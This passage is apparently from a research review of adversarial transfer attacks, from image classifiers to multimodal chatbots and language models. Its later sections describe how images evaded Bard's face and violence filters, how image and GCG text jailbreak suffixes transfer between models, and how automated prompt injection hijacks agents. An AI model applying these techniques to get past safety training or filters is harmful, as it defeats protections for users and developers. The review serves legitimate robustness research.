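Two other studies from 2021 found the same imbalance. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers (2021)* links it to frequency, since transformers rely less on fine, rapidly changing patterns. An attack on a convolutional network uses much of its budget on such patterns, which a transformer largely ignores. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks (2021)* gives a similar explanation. It also reports the imbalance for attacks that work by querying a model, so the gradients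 of transformers are unlikely to be the cause. If the frequency explanation is right, blurring the gradient should help an attack on transformers, but in the 2026 benchmark it made three of the four transformers harder to fool.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested whether a defender could exploit the low transfer by choosing at random between a transformer and a convolutional Big Transfer model for each image. Images built on the transformer alone fooled the other model 26.3 per cent of the time, so one might expect this defence to fail on about 63 per cent of them. The team then attacked both models at once by adding the Big Transfer model's gradient to the transformer's, which they weighted by the parts of the image the transformer attends to. This fooled the pair 91.8 per cent of the time, so an image that fools both models nearly always exists within the perturbation budget. Because the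 attack used both models, this test cannot show whether such an image exploits one shared weakness or two separate ones. The linear and quadratic classifiers in Tramèr's experiment shared no weakness, yet an attacker could still fool both by adding two perturbations together.

### Transfer as a measure of similarity

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) used transfer to measure how similar two models are. They built adversarial images on model A and tested them on model B, and vice versa, then took the logarithm of the average success rate over the photographs that both models classify correctly. They applied this to 69 ImageNet networks of similar accuracy (79 to 83 per cent), excluding any trained on extra data, with a perturbation budget of 8.

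They also trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer many times in different ways. The table shows their average scores, converted from logarithms to approximate success rates in per cent.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69 | 67 |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 57 | 68 |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26 | 31 |
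| Architecture (average over all 69 networks) | 15 | 15 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that changing a model's architecture makes it more different than retraining the same architecture does. Their figures support this, but the training method also has a large effect. Changing the training method for the same ResNet-50 cuts transfer from about 69 to 26 per cent, and the 69 architectures also differ partly in training method. The score averages transfer in both directions between two models, so it hides the imbalance between transformers and convolutional networks.

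An analysis of 13 design choices found that the basic type of network mattered most for transfer. The first layer, which turns pixels into the network's internal representation, mattered about as much as components such as normalisation and attention. When the networks were sorted into ten groups by transfer, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was grouped with the Swin transformer. Both begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so the gap between convolutional networks and transformers may be partly a difference in how they cut up the image. The scores changed little under other attacks, including MI-FGSM and variance tuning.

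### Whether fooled models make the same mistake

Two models that share a weakness should give the same wrong answer, whereas a perturbation that only disrupts both could push them to different ones. Nakkiran found that models of the same design often make the same mistake. A new ResNet-18 gave the attacker's chosen label 52.1 per cent of the time, and 82.5 per cent when he limited the L2 norm instead. Some agreement is likely by chance, since there are only ten classes.

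In early ImageNet experiments, Liu and colleagues rarely got a chosen label to transfer from one network to another, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition (2020)*, a survey, describes a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all. By 2026, however, the best targeted attack in the benchmark transferred the chosen label from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer about 40% of the time. Two such different networks are very unlikely to agree on one of a thousand classes that often by chance, so these images must contain something that both networks use as evidence for the chosen class.

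The shared features that make attacks transfer may look different depending on the attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans (2018)* describes perturbations that developed patterns meaningful to people when optimised against many models at once. Awad and colleagues similarly attribute the strong transfer of attacks from adversarially trained surrogates to robust features that extend across architectures. The shared features are therefore probably not all of the fragile, invisible kind that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

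### Crowded features

The newest theory offers a possible explanation for why similar data should produce similar weaknesses. A network usually represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition (2025)* argues that attacks exploit this interference, and that correlations in the training data determine which features overlap. In small synthetic models, the attacks found by gradient methods had a cosine similarity above 0.92 with those the theory predicted. Transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' arrangements of features became more alike.

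*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* reports that models without adversarial training have about twice as much interference as robust ones. This fits the theory, though adversarial training also changes many other things in a network. The synthetic result is better evidence because the researchers could vary the arrangement of features and see transfer change as a result. It does not yet show that interference explains transfer between large image classifiers.

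### Shared flaw, shared data or better optimisation

An adversarial example may transfer because the two models have the same flaw, because they resemble each other after learning from the same data, or only because the attack was strong enough to find some overlap between them. All three explanations can be true of the same image, but they lead to different predictions.

Sharing the same training images is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Demontis and colleagues trained surrogate and victim on separate images, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013, and attacks still transferred. Hwang's 69 networks all learned from the same ImageNet photographs, yet their average transfer rate was about 15 per cent. Mahmood's transformers and Big Transfer models had both also trained on a larger collection, but images built on the Big Transfer models fooled the transformers only a tenth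 of the time. Data from the same source may still be necessary, since even the separate training sets were halves of one collection. Tramèr and colleagues computed a perturbation from class averages without using a model, which shows that the data can create a shared weakness.

The best evidence that architectures share a flaw is that a new model can learn from the perturbations. Ilyas's altered images taught other architectures to classify real photographs, while Nakkiran's non-transferable ones did not teach even a network of the same design. Transfer of a chosen label to an unseen architecture is further evidence. Non-targeted success is much weaker evidence, because the victim model can misclassify an image for unrelated reasons. For example, *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems (2026)* finds that none of its models, which include a transformer,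 a support vector machine and spiking neural networks, is completely robust to transferred examples. But it measures transfer as one minus the victim's accuracy, which counts the victim's ordinary errors as transfer, and even a few errors would make a model "not completely robust".

Optimisation is the easiest of the three to isolate, because one can hold both models fixed and change only the attack. In the 2026 benchmark, the best newer attack fooled a vision transformer far more often than MI-FGSM did with the same ResNet-50 surrogate. Neither model had changed, so MI-FGSM had missed most of the overlap in their weaknesses. A low transfer rate therefore does little to show whether two models share a weakness, and the low rates that Mahmood and Hwang measured with older attacks are lower limits on the overlap. A high rate is evidence of shared weakness only if the attack never used the victim,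 so success against a held-out model means more than success against every member of the ensemble used to craft the attack.

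## Transfer attacks on multimodal chat models since 2023

In 2023 commercial chatbots began to accept pictures, which gave transfer attacks a new kind of target. The multimodal models behind these chatbots usually have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers (embeddings), a small network called the projector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The companies keep the weights secret, and usually most of the design.

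Multimodal chat models answer in sentences rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide how wrong a model's description of a picture must be for an attack to count as a success. The surrogates have changed too. Many open multimodal models use ready-made encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. Attackers assume that a closed model's encoder represents pictures in a similar way, so they attack a few open encoders and often leave out the language model.

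### Tsinghua's attack on Bard

The Tsinghua group tried this on Google's chatbot Bard in September 2023. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered 100 images from the 2017 contest with a budget of 16. One version of their attack pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from the original's on several surrogate encoders $f_i$ at once:

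$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i} \lVert f_i(x^{adv}) - f_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

One version used CLIP, a vision transformer and the open multimodal model BLIP-2 as surrogates. The other used three complete open multimodal models and raised the probability of one prescribed sentence. Lowering the probability of a single correct description would not have worked, because the model could give another correct one. Both versions combined the group's common weakness attack with SSA and ran for 500 steps.

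The embedding attack made Bard misidentify the main object 22 per cent of the time, and the attack through complete models did so 10 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because image encoders resemble each other more than language models do. They then gave the images from the embedding attack to three other chatbots. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Chatbot | Wrong main object, original images | Wrong main object, altered images | Altered images refused |
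|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Bing Chat | 2 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| ERNIE Bot | 4 | 86 | 0 |

An attack did not count as a success if the model got only the colour, number of objects or background wrong. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's high rate to its vague descriptions of noisy images that Bing Chat would have refused, so some of the 45 per cent may be failures to recognise anything. Refusals also affect the ranking. Of the 70 images Bing Chat described, it got 26 wrong, or 37 per cent, against 23 per cent for Bard.

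The attack's 22 successes on 100 images are compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 31 per cent. The evidence that combining encoders helped is weaker because it comes from only 20 images, so a single image changes the rate by five percentage points. Attacks using one encoder succeeded on 0 to 5 per cent of these images, those using two on 10 to 15 per cent, and those using all three on 20 per cent.

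The group also attacked the filters that made Bard reject images of faces and violent or pornographic images. Using open detectors as surrogates, it got 36 of 100 violent or pornographic images past the filter. The face filter let through only 4 to 8 per cent of faces at a perturbation budget of 16. At 32, it let through 38 per cent of the faces from a low-resolution collection and 7 per cent from a high-resolution one. The group posted its adversarial images for others to try on the project page *Attack Bard* (2023).

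### Making the model see a chosen picture

A targeted attack on a chat model starts with two pictures, say a panda and a dog, and alters the panda picture until the model describes a dog. In 2023, Zhao, Pang and colleagues used CLIP and a related model as surrogates for this attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Pang had been on Tsinghua's contest team. Their method moves the altered picture's embedding closer to the target picture's, which works better than moving it closer to a caption's.

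It almost never worked on the commercial models of 2025, with success rates of 0 to 2 per cent in tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their own attack adds one step. Before computing each gradient, it crops a random part covering between half and all of the altered picture and enlarges the crop to full size. Without cropping, the altered picture was closest to the chosen one on the surrogates but transferred worst. Random resizing had reduced the same kind of overfitting in attacks on classifiers.

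Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as surrogates, 100 contest images, a budget of 16 and 300 steps. The victim model described both the altered and the chosen picture, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.3 counting as success. The team also listed keywords for each chosen picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many the description matched. The table gives results in per cent.

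| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 15 |
| o1 | 94 | 83 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 30 | 3 |

The success rate of over 90 per cent in the paper's title holds for the three OpenAI models under the loosest of these criteria. For GPT-4o, at least 13 of the 95 successes matched none of the keywords. The loosest criterion is still a meaningful test, because the 2023 method almost never met it. Tsinghua's attack on Bard met it 4 to 9 per cent of the time, though its designers had mainly tested whether it could make a description wrong, which is easier.

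The success rate also depends heavily on the budget. As the budget shrank from 16 to 8 to 4, the rate fell from 95 to 82 to 26 per cent against GPT-4o, and from 29 to 5 to 1 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering were about as easy to fool as the others. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because they reason in text, after the same image components have processed the picture.

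### Newer models and stricter tests

The largest recent comparison is by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They altered 1,000 contest images with a budget of 16 and raised the success threshold to 0.5, the level at which they consider two descriptions to share a subject. Their attack uses five open encoders and matches parts of the two pictures as well as the whole. It also averages gradients over brighter, darker and recoloured copies, extending the darkened copies that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of the better of two recent attacks on each victim model. The team tested the last five models in August 2026.

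| Victim | Better of two earlier attacks | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
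| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The two weakest attacks in the study succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against each of the first six models. Unrelated pictures therefore hardly ever pass the test by chance, and the high rates reflect something the open encoders and the closed models share.

The first six rows slightly overstate how well an attacker without queries would do, because Jia and colleagues chose several of the attack's settings by measuring success on those six models, not the last five. They chose the settings on 100 pairs of pictures, where the attack averaged 85.5 per cent, compared with 75.0 on the full 1,000. The two earlier attacks also did about 10 points better on the small set, so its pictures were probably just easier. This is a reason to be careful with any result from 100 images, including those for Bard and GPT-4o.

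OpenAI's models have become harder to fool on this test, while those of Anthropic and Google show no clear trend. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models, in a different test where the attacker alters both a picture and its caption and asks the model whether they match. In 2025 Li's attack worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, but in Jia's comparison it succeeded 22 to 29 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 43 to 54 per cent on the two Claude models. An attack's success on one company's model is therefore weak evidence of its success on another's, or on the next version.

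*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports similar rates on Claude, with 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from all three companies describing a panda as a dog through their ordinary websites, so such images can survive whatever processing a website applies. These examples were selected as illustrations, and the attack may not be a pure transfer attack because it is guided by models' responses.

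Success rates are much lower at a higher threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results on 1,000 pairs with the threshold at 0.9, which requires the two descriptions to agree almost completely. Its attack, the strongest in the comparison, succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4, 4.0 on Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1 on Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks can often change the subject a model reports, but they rarely make it describe the whole chosen scene.

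Simple defences help only partly. On the 100 easier pairs, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia's attack from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, similar to the one that came fourth in the 2017 contest, lowered it to 60.5 per cent, and a trained purifier lowered it to 58.7.

### Images meant to override refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input, such as an image, that overrides this training. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images so that a model would answer a whole set of harmful requests. Across more than 40 open multimodal models, the images always worked on the models used to make them, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any other.

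Images did not transfer even when the attacked model and the victim shared an image encoder or a language model. Attacking eight models at once produced an image that worked on all eight but still did not transfer to others. Transfer appeared only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on some additional data, the victim's score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of one victim together brought the score close to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

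They suggest that an image may offer too much freedom. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ forms, against at most $10^{100}$ for a short text jailbreak, so the optimiser can easily find an image that works only on the models it was optimised against. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a contest photograph has roughly $10^{400{,}000}$ altered versions even with a budget of 16, and attacks on those photographs do transfer.

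Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different account, in which an attack on the input can transfer but an attack on a model's internal representation cannot, unless the two models' representations line up. Their simplest case has two networks that compute the same function in different ways:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

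Here $\phi(x)$ is the first network's representation of the input, $w$ holds its output weights, and $Q$ is an invertible matrix that rearranges the representation. A change to $x$ affects both networks identically because they are the same function, but a change $\delta$ to the representation moves the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. Suppose the first network takes its output from the first of two internal numbers and the second network takes its output from the second. Raising the first number then changes only the first network's output. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the second network's output typically moves about 1 per cent as much as the first's.

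Experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel perturbations transferred between them, but perturbations of their inner layers mostly did not. In language models, optimised internal vectors transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They hardly transferred between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05. Text jailbreaks, however, can transfer between multimodal models.

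Gupta and colleagues treat an image jailbreak as a change to the language model's internal state, because the image arrives through a projector that differs from model to model. No two of the multimodal models they compared had similar representations just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the projector's output directly, the jailbreaks did transfer between models.

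A weakness of this explanation is that pixels are ordinarily considered input data, and images that cause wrong descriptions also pass through the projector, yet they transfer to closed models most of the time. Gupta and colleagues do not test such images in their main experiments. These images probably transfer because every projector has to learn to pass on "dog" when the encoder detects a dog, since describing pictures requires it. An image that resembles a dog to several encoders can therefore mislead many models, however each one stores the information. By contrast, nothing in training makes models agree on which strange picture should switch off a refusal. The Bard study is consistent with this, since its attack on encoders alone transferred twice as well as its attack on complete models. But this is an inference, and the two lines of work also differ in their optimisation methods and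 victim models.

Better optimisation seems to recover some transfer. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) made images on one open model, Qwen-VL, with a budget of 32, and tested them on three closed models from 2024 using four sets of harmful requests. On average, GPT-4 judged the attack successful 17.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o (10.0 for an older method), 29.6 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.9) and 34.8 on Gemini 1.5 Pro (11.6). These averages are rough because the rates vary widely with the requests, from 11.4 to 58.7 per cent on Gemini. The lead over the older method is more informative, and suggests that some of the failure in 2024 came from the attacks rather than the models.

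## Jailbreak suffixes that transfer between language models

Text jailbreaks sometimes work on models they were not developed on, but image jailbreaks rarely do. A jailbreak suffix is text that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a chat model comply when it would normally refuse. A computer search picks the text, which mostly looks like gibberish. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open models to find suffixes that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

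### From pixels to tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The search looks for a suffix $s$ that makes each surrogate $k$ likely to open its answer to each harmful request $x_i$ with words of agreement, $y_i$:

$$\min_s \sum_{k}\sum_{i} -\log p_k(y_i \mid x_i, s)$$

A model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer. A token cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can, so the search uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. It tries a sample of them, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. Zou and colleagues call this method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.

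| | Tsinghua's non-targeted attack (2017) | Suffix search (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Every pixel value, by small steps | One whole token at a time |
| What the gradient does | Sets the direction of each step | Shortlists replacements to test |
| Goal | Any wrong label | An answer that complies |
| Limit on the change | At most ε per pixel value | The length of the suffix |
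| What one perturbation must work on | One photograph | Many requests |
| Surrogates | Eight image classifiers | Two or four chat models |

In 2017, attacks that aimed at a chosen label hardly transferred. A jailbreak suffix also aims at a chosen outcome, but a much broader one. An image classifier picks among a thousand labels, whereas a chat model mostly either refuses a harmful request or complies, and any compliant answer counts as a success.

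The attacker types the suffix, so it does not need to be hard to see. Zou and colleagues point out that this makes success easier to define than in earlier attacks on text classifiers, where changing too many words could change the correct answer. A model should not help with a harmful request, whatever text is added to it.

Combining surrogates is harder with text than with images. All the 2017 classifiers took pixels as input, so an attacker could combine any of them. GCG adds up the surrogates' gradients for each token in the vocabulary, which is straightforward only if the models share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, two closely related families of chat models derived from Meta's LLaMA.

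### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues built each suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 388 others. The table gives success rates, as percentages, on commercial models.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None, but the request asks for an agreeing opening | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Built on two Vicuna models (better of two suffixes) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
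| Built on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row gives the best-known figures, but it counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. Each individual suffix succeeded less than half the time on every model. Joining three suffixes into one raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6 per cent but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous, because the team sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them complied.

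Success rates differ greatly between model families. Adding the Guanaco surrogates raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 per cent but did not help on GPT-4, and almost nothing worked on Claude 2. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each row of results used only one or two suffixes.

Longer searches could reduce transfer. In a run on all four surrogates, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the surrogates was still slowly decreasing. I-FGSM shows the same pattern on images.

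Zou and colleagues suggested that the rates on GPT models were high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Image attacks were already known to transfer better between a model and its copy. If this explanation is right, the low rates on Claude might reflect the choice of surrogates more than Claude's robustness. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

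Copying cannot be the whole explanation, since the Vicuna suffixes also worked on PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They found that a suffix built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred best, but they averaged this result over several commercial models, so it does not show that the suffix worked especially well against Claude.

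### Replications on more models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment with 13 open models as targets. They used three of the surrogate combinations from 2023 and built three suffixes on each. They measured how much adding a suffix increased the rate of harmful answers, and used a separate model to judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues had relied on matching phrases and, where needed, human judgment.

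Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B but had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. The last three had all gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack.

Meade and colleagues tried nine combinations of preference-trained models as surrogates, and none produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not even transfer to the 13-billion-parameter version, or the other way round.

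This part of the evidence is weaker because many of these searches failed on the surrogate itself. Three suffixes built on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average, after searches of up to 24 hours. A suffix that doesn't work on its own surrogate can't show whether two models share a weakness. The failures of the Vicuna suffixes are stronger evidence, because Vicuna is easy to attack. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes are impossible.

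They also reproduced the 2023 result on GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 is an exception to their pattern because it was vulnerable despite preference training. Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, so the exception fits the explanation that Zou and colleagues proposed.

In another experiment, they trained a base model on the answers of the preference-trained Llama 2. The copy learned to refuse, giving harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of the requests in five safety tests, compared with 0.0 per cent for the original. But GCG broke it within a few steps, so it had not learned the original's resistance to suffixes.

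Text suffixes also transfer unevenly between multimodal models given no image. Gupta and colleagues built suffixes on two of 16 models at a time and tested them on the other 14. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models tested, and was often higher on those that shared a language model with one of the two used to build it. The average transfer rate therefore depends heavily on which models a study tests.

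### Momentum in suffix search

*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) applies the momentum idea from Tsinghua's attack to GCG. The method shortlists replacement tokens using a weighted average of past and present gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. When it builds a suffix for several requests, the average carries over from one request to the next, which should favour tokens that help with all of them.

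They compared the two methods on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in runs a small fraction of GCG's usual length. All figures in the table are success rates in per cent, except the number of steps.

| Measure | Model attacked | GCG | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | Vicuna | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| One request at a time | Mistral | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| Average steps needed, one request | Vicuna | 12.62 | 12.55 |
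| Average steps needed, one request | Mistral | 5.88 | 5.77 |
| One suffix for many requests | Vicuna | 38.1 | 48.6 |
| One suffix for many requests | Mistral | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| Transfer from the other model | Vicuna | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Transfer from the other model | Mistral | 46.0 | 51.3 |

Momentum saved almost no steps. The acceleration Zhang and Wei describe is a higher success rate after a fixed short run, and it is clear only when one suffix has to work for many requests on Vicuna. Even then, results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points across five runs.

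Momentum's gains in transfer are small. Without any suffix, Vicuna already complied with 3.0 per cent of the requests and Mistral with 42.5 per cent, according to a test that looks for refusal phrases. Transferred suffixes raised compliance on Vicuna by 8.3 percentage points without momentum and 9.3 with it, and on Mistral by 3.5 points without momentum and 8.8 with it. The experiment covers only two models, whereas in the image benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, momentum raised average success by more than 10 points over 13 models.

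One likely reason for the difference is that momentum helps image attacks mainly by keeping small steps from cancelling out, a benefit that does not exist for text, where the attack replaces whole tokens. GCG also checks the true loss of each candidate, so a poor gradient does less harm. In an experiment on one small model, another team found that drawing candidate tokens at random worked about as well as using the gradient. If the gradient carries so little information, averaging it over several steps cannot add much.

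### Similar models and suppressed refusals

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether similar models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes, role-play and unusual encodings, to 313 harmful requests, and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They sampled ten answers to each prompt because a single answer can be a fluke.

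To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to each one. The similarity score is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the lists share 60 prompts, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. The score does not depend directly on how the models refuse, because all the prompts are harmless.

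A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer in these models.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more alike, much as Zou and colleagues had suggested. They trained one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the first model's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. The largest increase came from training a Qwen model on Gemma's answers, which raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. Jailbreaks transferred better from the trained model than from the original in all three pairs they tried, and so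 did suffixes built specifically on the trained model.

This is the best evidence so far for Zou and colleagues' explanation of the GPT-3.5 result. It also shows that an attacker can improve a surrogate by sending the victim only harmless queries, though it takes many of them, so this is not a pure transfer attack. The measure of transfer averages only over jailbreaks that are strong on the surrogate, and training changes which ones those are, so part of the gain may come from a better selection of jailbreaks.

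Angell's finding is compatible with the argument of Gupta and colleagues that attacks on the input can transfer even when two models store information differently, because the two studies define similar representations differently. Rotating a model's internal space stops internal perturbations from transferring, but every prompt keeps the same neighbours, so Angell's score would be 1, the maximum. Text attacks seem to need models that group prompts in similar ways, whichever internal directions they use.

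Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied what a successful suffix does inside a model. They built on the finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activations, calculated by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They measured how far a suffix moves a request's activation backward along this direction and how far it moves the activation perpendicular to it.

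Suppose the refusal direction is the first of two coordinates. If a request sits at (5, 1) and adding a suffix moves it to (2, 3), the push away from refusal is 3 and the sideways shift is 2.

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests other than those used to create them. The push was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. With the other measures held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in the other models. Similarity in meaning between two requests barely mattered.

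Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is hard to attack, transferred to the easier Qwen 2.5 much more often than Qwen suffixes transferred to Llama. The push still predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to analyse. *Snare* (2026) likewise found that, of three surrogates, Llama-3-8B produced the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures. A suffix that works on a resistant model may have to suppress refusal more thoroughly, though neither study tested this directly.

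When Ball and colleagues changed the search to reward a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, and stronger rewards made it worse. The push describes a successful jailbreak better than it explains why a suffix built on one model also suppresses refusal in another. Similar representations in the two models may be the missing part of the explanation.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers (2025)* proposes a different internal mechanism, in which the suffix dominates the model's attention just before the answer begins. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated attention more, even among attempts that the model refused, so the effect is not simply a by-product of success. However, "universal" here means across requests to one model, and the same suffix may not dominate attention in another.

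### Newer models and their safeguards

Attacks developed on a small open model mostly transferred poorly to the commercial models of 2025. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They used GCG, with Qwen3-4B as the surrogate, to find text to place around the hidden instruction. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, for text built for one task and text built for many.

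| Victim | Built for one task | Built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2 | Below 2 |

These rates cover only 20 combinations of task and instruction. They also include only attempts that had worked on the surrogate, so they overstate what an attacker would achieve overall. Some of the transfer within the Qwen family may come from the hidden instruction itself. Without any added text, the instruction worked on the surrogate about a quarter of the time in one of the four test settings and a fifth of the time in another.

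An attacker who can query GPT-5 can do better than one who relies on transfer. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the hidden text and revise it after seeing how the GPT-5 agent under attack responded, 4.7 per cent of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded for 30 per cent of the combinations. The attacker needs a capable model to write the text, as the success rate was only 0.4 per cent with the smaller GPT-5 mini as the writer.

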